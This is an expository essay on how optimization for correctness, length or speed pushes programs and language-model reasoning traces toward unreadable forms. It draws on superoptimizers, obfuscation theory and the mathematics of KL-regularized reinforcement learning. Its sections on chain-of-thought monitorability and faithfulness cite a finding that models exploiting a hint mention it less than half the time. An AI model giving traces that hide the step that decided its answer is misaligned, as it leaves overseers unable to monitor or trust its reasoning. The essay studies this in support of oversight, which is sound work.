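# Why optimization pressure drives correct programs and reasoning toward unreadable forms

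## Why a correct program need not be a readable one

A computer program is correct if it gives the right output for every input, and readable if a competent person can follow how it gets there. A program can be correct without being readable, and so can a mathematical proof or the step-by-step reasoning that an AI language model writes before it answers. Compilers, program-search tools and AI training runs often score their results on correctness alone, or on correctness plus speed or length, and people frequently struggle to follow those results.

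The sign function is small enough to show the gap in full. It takes a whole number and returns 1 if the number is positive, -1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero:

```
if x > 0:  return 1
if x < 0:  return -1
if x == 0: return 0
```

Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, gives a version for Intel x86 processors that does the same job in three machine instructions:

```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

Here `ax` and `dx` are registers, slots inside the processor that each hold a 16-bit number. The input starts in `ax` and the answer ends up in `dx`. The instruction `cwd` fills `dx` with copies of the sign bit of `ax`, which makes `dx` equal to -1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise. Then `neg ax` subtracts `ax` from 0. Nothing afterwards uses the negated number, and the instruction is there only for its effect on the carry flag, a single bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction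 carries or borrows past the top digit of a register. According to Oracle's *x86 Assembly Language Reference Manual*, `neg` sets this flag to 1 unless the value was 0. Finally, `adc` ("add with carry") adds `dx` and the carry flag to `dx`.

| Input | `dx` after `cwd` | Carry after `neg ax` | `dx` after `adc dx, dx` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| -5 | -1 | 1 | -1 - 1 + 1 = -1 |
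| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

The only input that looks dangerous is -32,768, because its positive counterpart does not fit into 16 bits. According to *Assembly Language Help*, `neg` leaves this value unchanged but still sets the carry flag, so the answer is again -1. Even a tester who tried all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit register could not tell the two versions apart by their answers, because both would be right every time.

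The three instructions come from the appendix of Massalin's *Superoptimizer*, a 1987 paper about a tool that searches for the shortest or fastest program equivalent to a given one, meaning one that gives the same output for every input. Massalin worked mainly with the Motorola 68020 processor, on which a standard C compiler needed nine instructions for the sign function. Massalin estimated that most programmers writing by hand would need eight, and clever ones six. The search found a version with four, and on Intel's 8086 three were enough. Massalin called the logic of the four-instruction version "really convoluted" and expected readers to ask where the conditional jumps had gone. The search had found a way to compute the sign without them, so the program lacks the division into cases that makes the plain version easy to follow.

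### What the score leaves out

Programmers write longer code than the machine needs so that other programmers can understand it. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes source code as two channels in one text. The algorithmic channel determines what the machine executes. The natural-language channel, made of names and comments, has no effect on execution and exists for people. Many texts can carry the same intended meaning, and the machine executes that meaning whichever text the programmer picks. A human reader has to infer the meaning from cues and guesses. For example, someone who sees a function correctly named `quicksort` can skip stepping through it. Casalnuovo and colleagues write $p(m \mid \ell)$ for the probability that a reader recovers the meaning $m$ from the text $\ell$, and they expect it to fall when the names are odd or the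 structure is unfamiliar.

*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which a developer called Doris writes for readers who can work out the meaning of any code as reliably and efficiently as a machine. She is then free to write her program in "bizarre (but correct)" ways. Real colleagues lack this ability, but a developer whose code only has to pass an automated test has the same freedom as Doris.

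A search or training process has the same freedom as Doris when it runs on a correctness-only objective, a score that depends only on whether the result is right. Optimization pressure is the push such a process exerts toward whatever raises its score. A correctness-only objective puts no direct pressure on names, order or structure. Clear and unclear programs score the same if both are correct, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether the text becomes more or less readable. Once the score also depends on length or speed, making a program clearer can lower its score.

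Readability, which many papers call legibility, also depends on the reader. It usually means how easily a competent person can follow a text or program without outside help, but competence varies. A newcomer to x86 needs a manual to get through the three instructions, while an expert may recognise whole groups of instructions at a glance. Massalin noticed that the same idioms recurred in the search results. For example, one pair of instructions extracts a number's sign in both the sign and absolute-value routines. Massalin hoped to compile a list of these idioms, which would make the code easier to read without changing it. A program that checks equivalence can process either version and doesn't need names.

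Researchers also have not settled on who should be able to read a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its answer (also called its chain of thought). *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that some researchers ask people to judge traces while others use an AI judge. It adds that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. A high rating from a strong AI judge is therefore weak evidence that a person could follow the text.

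### Compression, drift and padding

Text becomes unreadable by at least three routes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Compression saves length or time by removing words or steps that help a reader, as in the x86 sign function. Reasoning traces can be compressed in the same way. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a reward that favoured shorter traces among correct answers. An AI judge rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether all the needed reasoning is there) and for legibility. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score, the geometric mean of the two ratings, fell slightly from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps. We can't tell from this score how much of the loss came from missing steps and how much from harder wording.

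Drift is a change in wording that happens when the score does not constrain the wording. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give an example from a small model they trained on school arithmetic, rewarding only the final answer. In a word problem about grooming a dog, the model's trace conflates the cost of the dog, which the problem never states, with the cost of the grooming. The swap does not make the trace shorter. The phrase no longer has its ordinary meaning, and a reader has to work out the new one from context.

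Padding is useless material that accumulates because nothing removes it. Massalin's tool was looking for the shortest program, so it threw out any candidate containing a sequence such as "move X,Y; move X,Y", which copies the same value to the same place twice. A process that scored only the output would not favor removing the second copy or any further copies. A length penalty removes padding but also encourages compression.

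### A clear trace can be wrong about the computation

Faithfulness is a separate property. A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Stale comments in code pose a similar problem. If a programmer changes the code but forgets to update the comment, the program still runs, because comments aren't executed. The comment now misleads anyone who trusts it, and is more likely to do so if it is well written.

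*TRACE* (2026) argues that a language model can produce a plausible chain of steps because those words commonly go together in its training text, whether or not the steps led to the answer. The paper cites experiments in which answers stayed the same after researchers cut short or corrupted the chain, and others in which models that had exploited a hint mentioned it less than half the time. The x86 sign function, by contrast, is hard to read but entirely faithful, because its instructions are the steps that compute the result.

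People who want to supervise a model care about monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing. Monitorability requires a readable trace, but readability isn't enough if the trace leaves out the decisive step.

### How compilers and language models arrive at their output

A compiler translates the program a person wrote, the source code, into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers also rewrite the program to make it faster or smaller without changing its behaviour, which is called optimization. Massalin describes some standard techniques. The compiler may calculate a repeated expression once and reuse the result, move a calculation out of a loop if its value doesn't change there, or replace a multiplication by the loop counter with a running addition. A "peephole" optimizer scans short stretches of instructions and replaces them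 with smaller, faster equivalents from a table. Programmers can usually accept unreadable output because they keep working in the source code.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a single character. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The textbook chapter *Definitions & background*, by Manning, gives the probability of a whole text as the product $\prod_t P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$. A reasoning model writes its reasoning, called a trace, in the same way before it answers, so the answer depends on the trace as well as the question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model DeepSeek-R1 is asked for a poem about a goldfish. It tries out "gilded bowl" and "crystal globe" in its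 trace, then uses both in the first line of the poem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this dependence is unavoidable for hard enough tasks, because in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written tokens, which serve as working memory. Their argument implies that the trace contains useful information, but not that a person can decode it.

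Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities by rewarding some outputs over others. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, however the model reached it. Lambert's example asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the result in a box, and a short script extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the input 10. Training repeatedly samples several answers to each of many questions and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more probable.

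*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers sampled 16 outputs per question and scored each by subtracting the group's mean reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right output gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. The score applies to the whole output, including the trace, so a clear trace and a muddled one get the same +1.7 if both end in the right answer. A second reward covered format, chiefly whether the reasoning sat between the prescribed markers. The model became far better at competition mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

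Trainers can restrain this movement by tying the model to a reference model, which is the model from which reinforcement learning starts or to which they hold it close. The tie is a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model. Lambert writes the penalised reward as

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi_{RL} \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

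the task reward minus a coefficient $\lambda$ times the divergence between the two models. To estimate the divergence, the training software samples text from the model in training and adds up, token by token, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Suppose the trained model gives some word a probability of 0.5. If the reference model gave it 0.4, the word adds ln 1.25, about 0.2. If the reference gave it 0.001, the word adds ln 500, about 6.2. Text that the reference model would hardly ever have written becomes expensive. Readability itself appears nowhere in the formula, so the penalty can protect readable wording only if the reference model writes readably in the first place.

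The penalty for moving away from the reference model is often weak. DeepSeek-AI set its coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. Many newer recipes have no such penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set it to zero.

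### From programs to reasoning traces

When only results count, the effect on form is easier to isolate in programs than in reasoning traces, because a researcher can hold a program's behaviour exactly fixed and examine how its text changed. How far does such evidence apply to reasoning traces?

One reason to doubt that a language model's reasoning will become unreadable in the same way is that the model starts from human text. A superoptimizer assembles its candidates from bare instructions. A compiler starts from code that people wrote, but its output is for a processor, which doesn't need names or comments. Korbak and colleagues describe a strong "natural language prior" in language models, a tendency, learned before any reinforcement learning, to use words roughly as people do. Without pressure on wording, that tendency may simply persist. Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting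 that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. In their own experiments, outcome reward produced more drift than training on written solutions in the two models for which the task was new, and almost no extra drift in a third that could already do much of it. They tested three small models on one dataset, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

An unreadable trace also seems harder to decipher than an unreadable program. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) observes that a program has two readers, a person and the machine that runs it, while natural-language text has only the person. The paper quotes Donald Knuth, who urged programmers to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". A program written without that concern still has a fixed meaning, so a patient reader can look up `neg` in a manual and trace the number -5 through it. There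 is no manual for a trace whose words have drifted in meaning. If "the dog" has come to mean the grooming, a reader can only infer that from the surrounding sentences.

So a reasoning trace starts out much easier for people to read than machine code, but its meaning would be harder to recover if it became unreadable. We need evidence on how well the starting text keeps the wording from changing as training on outcomes grows. Korbak and colleagues note that in earlier training, nearly all the optimization pressure came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome reward doesn't require such data.

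## What mathematics says about equivalent programs

### Counting the ways to name five variables

Renaming a local variable throughout a function does not change what the function computes. Suppose a function has five local variables and a programmer names each one with a different word from a list of 10,000. There are 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996 ways to do this, just under $10^{20}$. The resulting programs are equally correct, so an objective that measures only correctness gives them the same score.

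A typical variable has several names that would help a reader. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, asked students and professional developers to name variables and functions in short programming scenarios. The median chance that two people would pick the same name was 6.9%. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) put it at 6.0%. In a scenario about credit-card benefits, some people used "benefit" and others "treat", "gift" or "bonus". Yet most developers usually understood a name that somebody else had chosen. If a variable's good names were all equally popular, a match rate of 6.9% would imply about 14 of them.

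If each variable has 100 good names, which is a generous estimate, then $100^5 = 10^{10}$ of the namings give every variable a good name, or one in ten billion. With 1,000 good names per variable, the share is still only one in 100,000. Many of the other namings would do harm. Feitelson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which misleading names were worse for readers than meaningless ones, such as consecutive letters of the alphabet.

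Suppose a process scores programs without regard to names, and at each step gives one of the five variables, picked at random, a random unused word from the list. If it starts from five well-chosen names, it needs about 11 steps on average to replace each of them at least once. After that, the naming is practically random, and the process spends about one step in ten billion among the helpful namings. The score does not favor unreadable names, but almost every available move leads away from readable ones and nothing steers the process back. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) remarks that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and that programmers must work hard to prevent it.

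The count does not prove that a process will move away from a readable starting point. A search that accepts only changes that raise the score will reject every pure renaming, because renaming leaves the score the same. It keeps the original names unless a change that raises the score also removes one. A search that also accepts ties can drift away from the original names. The count also gives a probability only if the process is equally likely to choose any of the 10,000 words. A language model that proposes names it has seen in human code draws from a tiny part of the $10^{20}$ possibilities and may stay there indefinitely.

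### Why a shortest program has almost no redundancy

Names can drift when the score doesn't depend on them. A score that rewards short programs hurts readability more, because much of what helps a reader takes up space. Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* defines the complexity $K(x)$ of a text $x$ as, informally, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the text.

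A shortest program is almost incompressible. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this. Let $p$ be a shortest program that outputs $x$, and let $|p|$ be its length in bits.

1. Take any program $q$ that prints the text of $p$.
2. Build a larger program from it: run $q$, then run whatever $q$ printed. The extra instructions take $c$ bits, and $c$ is the same for every $p$ and $q$.
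3. The larger program outputs $x$. No program that outputs $x$ is shorter than $p$, so $|q| + c \ge |p|$.

It follows that $K(p) \ge |p| - c$. The argument also works when $p$ computes a function, because the larger program can pass its input on to $p$. If $p$ has 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, no description of $p$ can be shorter than 9,900 bits, a saving of at most 1%. A program $k$ bits longer than the shortest one can shrink by at most $k + c$ bits, so programs near the minimum can't be compressed much either.

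Any regular pattern in a program can be used to shorten it. If the same name always followed the same keyword, a compressor could leave the name out and restore it later. So when a program is close to the minimum length, reading one part gives almost no help in predicting the next.

Printed English, by contrast, is about 80% redundant, according to an estimate cited by Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry about 4.8 bits of information, but in running text it carries about 1. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, got this estimate from a game in which people guessed the next character of a passage. According to *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), later online versions of the game gave 1.22 bits per character for English and 1.20 for Ukrainian. Zhong and colleagues also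 measured how well the language model Llama-3.3-70B predicted 925 stories from Reddit. They found about 3.7 bits per token, which is close to 1 bit per character at three to four characters per token.

This redundancy helps readers skim and correct misprints from the rest of the sentence, because they can partly predict the next word. Zhong and colleagues found lower information rates in children's stories than in fiction and poetry, which fits the idea that easy text is more predictable, although they did not test comprehension.

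Source code is redundant as well. Feitelson and colleagues cite a count of large open-source projects in which names made up about a third of the tokens and two thirds of the characters. A score that penalizes each character rewards removing most of this text. Veldhuizen, in *Software Libraries and Their Reuse*, calls source code "highly compressible to support readability" and describes programmers as balancing brevity against readability.

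The theorem implies nothing useful about very small programs. The x86 sign function from the previous section is only a few bytes long, probably less than the constant $c$, so the theorem doesn't explain its obscurity, which comes from a trick with the carry flag.

We usually cannot tell whether a large program is the shortest one for its output. *The Halting Probability Omega* explains why. Suppose a program $P$ searches all the proofs in some formal theory for a proof that a program larger than $P$ is the shortest one for its output. If $P$ finds one, it runs that larger program and returns the same output. But $P$ is smaller, so the proof must be wrong. If the theory proves only true statements, no such proof exists. A theory with $N$ bits of axioms therefore cannot prove that a program much longer than $N$ bits is the shortest one for its output.

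### Reusing code also makes it shorter

Programmers often compress code to make it clearer. When the same ten lines appear in six places, a programmer can move them into a function and call it from each place. The program gets shorter, and a reader has to understand the ten lines only once.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, automated this kind of compression. Their system solves small programming tasks and then looks for the function $f$ that minimises

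$$|f| + \sum_{\pi} |\text{rewrite}(\pi)|,$$

the length of the function plus the total length of all the solutions $\pi$ after the system has rewritten them to use it. In a set of text-editing tasks, many solutions contained the expression `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`. The compressor turned it into a function of its own, which amounts to the concept of a vowel. A consonant could then be "not a vowel", and functions for replacing consonants could build on that.

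However, the compressor labelled the vowel function `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's Codex model could solve new tasks using such a library. On text editing, the model solved on average 76.1% of test tasks with no library and only 53.2% with the unnamed functions. When another language model added names such as `vowel_regex` and short descriptions, the figure rose to 62.9%. On drawing tasks, the unnamed functions lowered the average from 32.1% to 21.0%, and names did not help at all. Grand and colleagues blame names and descriptions that were vague or wrong. Because the reader in these tests was an AI model, they are only indirect evidence about people. Programmers normally name a useful unit as they create it, but here compression found the unit without naming it, and in text editing the model made better use of it once a name and description were added.

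Which of two equivalent programs is shorter depends on how one measures length. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) rewrote groups of programs to share a library, and compared a plain count of tokens with "description length" under a language model. Description length is the sum of $-\log_2 P$ over all tokens, where $P$ is the probability the model gives each token. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 adds ten. A long, conventional name can therefore have a shorter description length than a short, cryptic one.

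Four judges compared 19 pairs of rewritten programs and chose the better version in each. Description length agreed best with their choices and token count agreed reasonably well, but the version with the lowest description length was not always the shortest. The test was small, and the judges were authors of the paper, although they did not know the scores. Their instructions also put reusable functions first and listed readability as one consideration among several. As an example of the effect of length alone, Kovačič and colleagues cite Perl golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest Perl program for a task, and call the results "famously incomprehensible".

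A length score can thus favour clear code if it measures length relative to the code that people usually write. The language model then makes the score depend on human conventions.

Reuse also has a limit. Veldhuizen describes the variety of programs in a field by a number $H$ between 0 and 1, and argues that libraries can supply at most a fraction $1 - H$ of the code on average. If $H$ is 0.3, programmers still have to write at least 30% of the code themselves on average. Once reuse reaches that limit, programmers have to find other ways to shorten programs further, and shortening names is an easy one.

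### Efficient messages look like noise

A call to a library function is short because most of the information sits in the library. That suits readers who know the library, while others have to look the function up. In communication theory the same dependence on the reader can become complete. Suppose a weather station sends one report a day, using this code:

| Weather | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
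| Sun | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 |

If the weather on one day is independent of the weather on other days, the average report takes 1.75 digits, and no code can have a lower average. The first digit of a report is 0 half the time, and so is each later digit, when there is one. The stream of digits is therefore statistically identical to a series of fair coin flips. Anyone with the table can read it, but it looks like noise to everyone else. A simpler code that used two digits for every report, with 00 for sun, would have a visible pattern because half of the pairs would be 00. This redundancy adds a quarter of a digit per report.

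Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extend this result of Shannon's to radio and light. For a fixed amount of energy, the signal that carries the most information has the same spectrum as the glow of a warm object. A receiver who doesn't know the format cannot tell the two apart, because any regularity that revealed the signal would mean the encoding wasn't optimal. Lachmann and colleagues call this a thought experiment and do not show how to build such a transmitter. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) adds that the result assumes no losses on the way. In practice, an efficient sender would avoid frequencies that interstellar matter absorbs, which would leave sharp gaps in the spectrum that natural sources do not have.

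A text that looks like noise does not necessarily carry a message, because real coin flips look the same as the weather reports and contain none.

### When an optimizer is also an obfuscator

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Software companies do this with practical tricks to protect their code, while cryptographers have looked for a version whose strength they can prove. Cryptographers usually study circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that take a fixed number of input bits. A circuit has no loops, so it always finishes, and anyone with enough time can check whether two circuits are equivalent by trying every input.

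Consider a procedure that goes through all possible circuits in a fixed order, starting with the smallest, and returns the first one equivalent to its input. Here are two circuits for the same function:

- (a AND b) OR (a AND c)
- a AND NOT (NOT b AND NOT c)

The procedure returns a AND (b OR c) for both circuits. The first designer split the problem into two cases and the second worked with negations, but nobody can tell from the output which circuit went in. A perfect superoptimizer that always broke ties the same way would do this to programs. It would map all $10^{20}$ versions of the five-variable function to a single output, losing about 66 bits of information about the original names. A tool that tried to restore the names could only guess them from what the code does.

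Barak and colleagues (2001) define an indistinguishability obfuscator as follows. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage. They point out that a very slow obfuscator of this kind certainly exists, which returns the first equivalent circuit of the same size as the input. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, describe a version that returns the smallest equivalent circuit. Both are far too slow to use in general. With 64 input bits, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ inputs to try for each candidate, and the number of candidates also grows exponentially with circuit size. Working superoptimizers avoid this problem by handling only very short programs. Faster obfuscators with provable strength are known, but the survey *Hopes, fears, and software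 obfuscation* calls them theoretical "proofs of concept" that are "extremely far from practical efficiency".

An obfuscator can erase a circuit's origin without hiding how the circuit works. For example, the circuit a AND (b OR c) is easier to read than either of the two it replaced. Goldwasser and Rothblum therefore asked how much an obfuscator can guarantee to hide. They call an obfuscator "best possible" if anything someone can efficiently learn from its output, they could also efficiently learn from any other equivalent circuit of the same size as the original.

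For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to indistinguishability. One direction has a short proof. Suppose someone learns a fact from the obfuscated version of one circuit. A second person, who has a different circuit of the same size that computes the same function, can obfuscate it and study the result in the same way. If no efficient test can tell the two obfuscated versions apart, the second person learns just as much.

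A best-possible obfuscation can still hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of a password check, which returns 1 for a single secret input and 0 for everything else. They write it as a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that looks at the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has exactly one smallest diagram, and a computer can find it quickly. If the password is 101, the smallest diagram checks that the first bit is 1, the second is 0 and the third is 1, so a reader sees the password immediately. This diagram is still a perfect best-possible obfuscation among decision diagrams, because a computer can quickly reduce any larger diagram for the same check to it. Adding pointless tests would make the diagram harder for a person to read, but by the definition it would hide nothing more.

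Black-box obfuscation is a stronger goal. The obfuscated program should reveal nothing that someone could not find out by running it on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Their proof starts with two programs that contain the same two secret strings, α and β:

- *C* returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- *D* takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

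Anyone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give *C* to *D* as input and get a 1. Someone who can only try inputs would first have to guess α, which has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values if the strings have 128 bits, so this person cannot tell *C* from a program that always returns zeros. Scrambled code still completely describes the function, and other programs can compute with it.

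Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, they also construct a family of programs for which an algorithm can quickly rebuild the original source code from any equivalent program. They call the example "somewhat contrived", and it leaves open how well an obfuscator could hide more ordinary programs.

### Compressible text can still be hard to read

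None of these theorems defines human readability, and compressibility is a poor substitute. The first million digits of π are extremely compressible, because a short program can print them, but a person sees no pattern in them. Conversely, the circuit a AND (b OR c) can't be built with fewer gates, yet it is easy to read.

In the definitions of obfuscation, the reader is any program that runs in a reasonable amount of time. Such a program can reduce a decision diagram with thousands of nodes to its smallest form, which few people would manage by hand, and good variable names don't help it. The probability $p(m \mid \ell)$ that Casalnuovo and colleagues use is closer to what programmers mean by readability, but estimating it requires experiments with people.

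## What mathematics says about rewarding only the answer

In an idealised case, we can calculate how an outcome reward changes the ratio of readable to unreadable traces. Suppose a reference model answers a single question in one of three ways. In 20% of its outputs, it reasons in plain words and gets the right answer. In 0.2%, it reasons in terse notes that are hard to follow and also gets the right answer. The other 79.8% are wrong. Among the correct traces, plain ones outnumber terse ones by 100 to 1 before training.

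### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write $y$ for a whole output (trace and answer), $r(y)$ for its reward, and $\pi_{ref}(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the reference model and the model in training. The penalty coefficient, which Lambert calls $\lambda$, is $\beta$ in most papers. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}.$$

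Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of where the maximum lies. Define a new distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)/\beta + \ln \pi_{ref}(y) = \ln p^*(y) + \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

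The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $p^*$ are the same. So the best possible model is $p^*$, which gives each output its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

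For any two outputs, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

With a pure outcome reward, every correct output gets a reward of 1, so the exponential factor between two correct outputs is 1 and their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference model. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor between a correct and a wrong output is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In the example, wrong answers practically disappear, and the trained model writes plain traces 99% of the time and terse ones 1% of the time. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong outputs filtered out. In this ideal case, the model becomes far more accurate and its correct traces remain as readable as before.

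GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat the same result as a defect. They want models to produce varied solutions, but no choice of $\beta$ will make a rare correct solution more common relative to a frequent one. This helps people who want to read the traces if the frequent solutions are readable.

The protection applies only when correct traces are compared with each other. If an unreadable style is more accurate, an outcome reward favours it for that reason alone. Suppose 90% of a reference model's traces are plain and 20% of those are right, while the other 10% are terse and 60% of those are right. Keeping only the correct traces leaves 18 plain ones for every 6 terse ones, so the plain share falls from 90% to 75%.

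A real model may also be unable to reach the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. The trained model picks each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot reliably copy the first symbol to the end unless all three are the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, training put 97% of the probability on the single sequence 000. The filtered reference model would have given about half of its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single symbol throughout. By analogy, a language model could lose a readable style because another style is easier to produce without mistakes. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative prediction, and the toy model is much cruder than a transformer.

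### A small length cost has a large effect

Now suppose the trainers subtract 0.001 from the reward for every token, and the terse traces are 80 tokens shorter than the plain ones. A terse trace then earns 0.08 more. With $\beta = 0.02$, its odds against a plain trace rise by a factor of $e^{0.08/0.02} = e^4$, or about 55. Odds of 1 to 100 become odds of 55 to 100, and terse traces go from 1% of the total to about 35%. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty:

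| $\beta$ | Factor in favour of terse traces | Terse share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 0.001 | $5.5 \times 10^{34}$ | practically 100% |

GX-Chen and colleagues write that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They add that the optimum is effectively a single solution when the coefficient is 0.001.

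Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty further. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training, each starting from a fresh copy of the latest model as its reference, have the same optimum as one round with $\beta / k$. Two rounds in our example would multiply the odds by $e^4$ twice and bring terse traces to 97%. The result assumes that every round reaches its optimum. In the paper's experiments, resets led to a better true reward than a lower $\beta$ did, so the two differ in practice. Without a length cost, resets leave the ratio unchanged in theory, because each round multiplies it by 1.

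Reversing the penalty, so that it punishes the model for giving low probability to text the reference model would write, doesn't help either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a model trained with this version also concentrates on the best-rewarded strategy once the reward gap is large compared with $\beta$. Solving the paper's equations for only the correct traces in our example gives a terse share of about 75%, more than twice the share under the usual penalty.

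Dividing scores by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek-AI did, can hide the size of a length penalty. Suppose a model gets a question right in all 16 samples, and 4 of the traces are terse. Their rewards differ only by the 0.08 length penalty. After the division, each terse trace scores about +1.7 and each plain one about -0.6, the same as if only the terse ones were right. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same scores. Some recipes, such as the one in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), leave out this division.

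The exponential can also favor clear writing. If a judge gives a clearly written final answer a reward 0.08 higher than a muddled one, the clear answer's odds rise by the same factor of 55. Such a reward affects whatever text the judge reads.

### Training without the penalty

Like the developers of Kimi K3, several smaller research teams leave out the KL penalty, for various reasons. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to zero because the penalty would discourage new behaviours, such as stopping reasoning early. *TACLer* (2026) removes it to "unlock the full potential" of the model, and *Aryabhata 2* omits it because a second model would not fit in the memory of the two graphics processors used for training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) is an exception, since its training with rare rewards collapsed without a penalty. However, that penalty kept the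 model close to its own most recent version, which steadies training but does not keep the text close to any fixed starting point.

Without the penalty, a model that always writes plain correct traces and one that always writes terse correct traces both get the maximum score, so which model results depends on the course of training.

We can work out the route exactly for a simple softmax model. It keeps one adjustable number $z_i$ for each possible output and gives that output the probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The expected reward is $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$, and its derivative is

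$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i (r_i - \bar r).$$

Gradient training moves each $z_i$ in proportion to this derivative. The logarithm of the ratio $p_i / p_j$ is $z_i - z_j$, so it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i (r_i - \bar r) - p_j (r_j - \bar r).$$

If both outputs are correct, then $r_i = r_j = 1$ and the right-hand side is $(p_i - p_j)(1 - \bar r)$. This is positive whenever $p_i > p_j$ and the model still makes mistakes, so the more common form gains probability relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this equation and traces the effect to the factor $p_i$, which makes an output's update proportional to how often the model already produces it.

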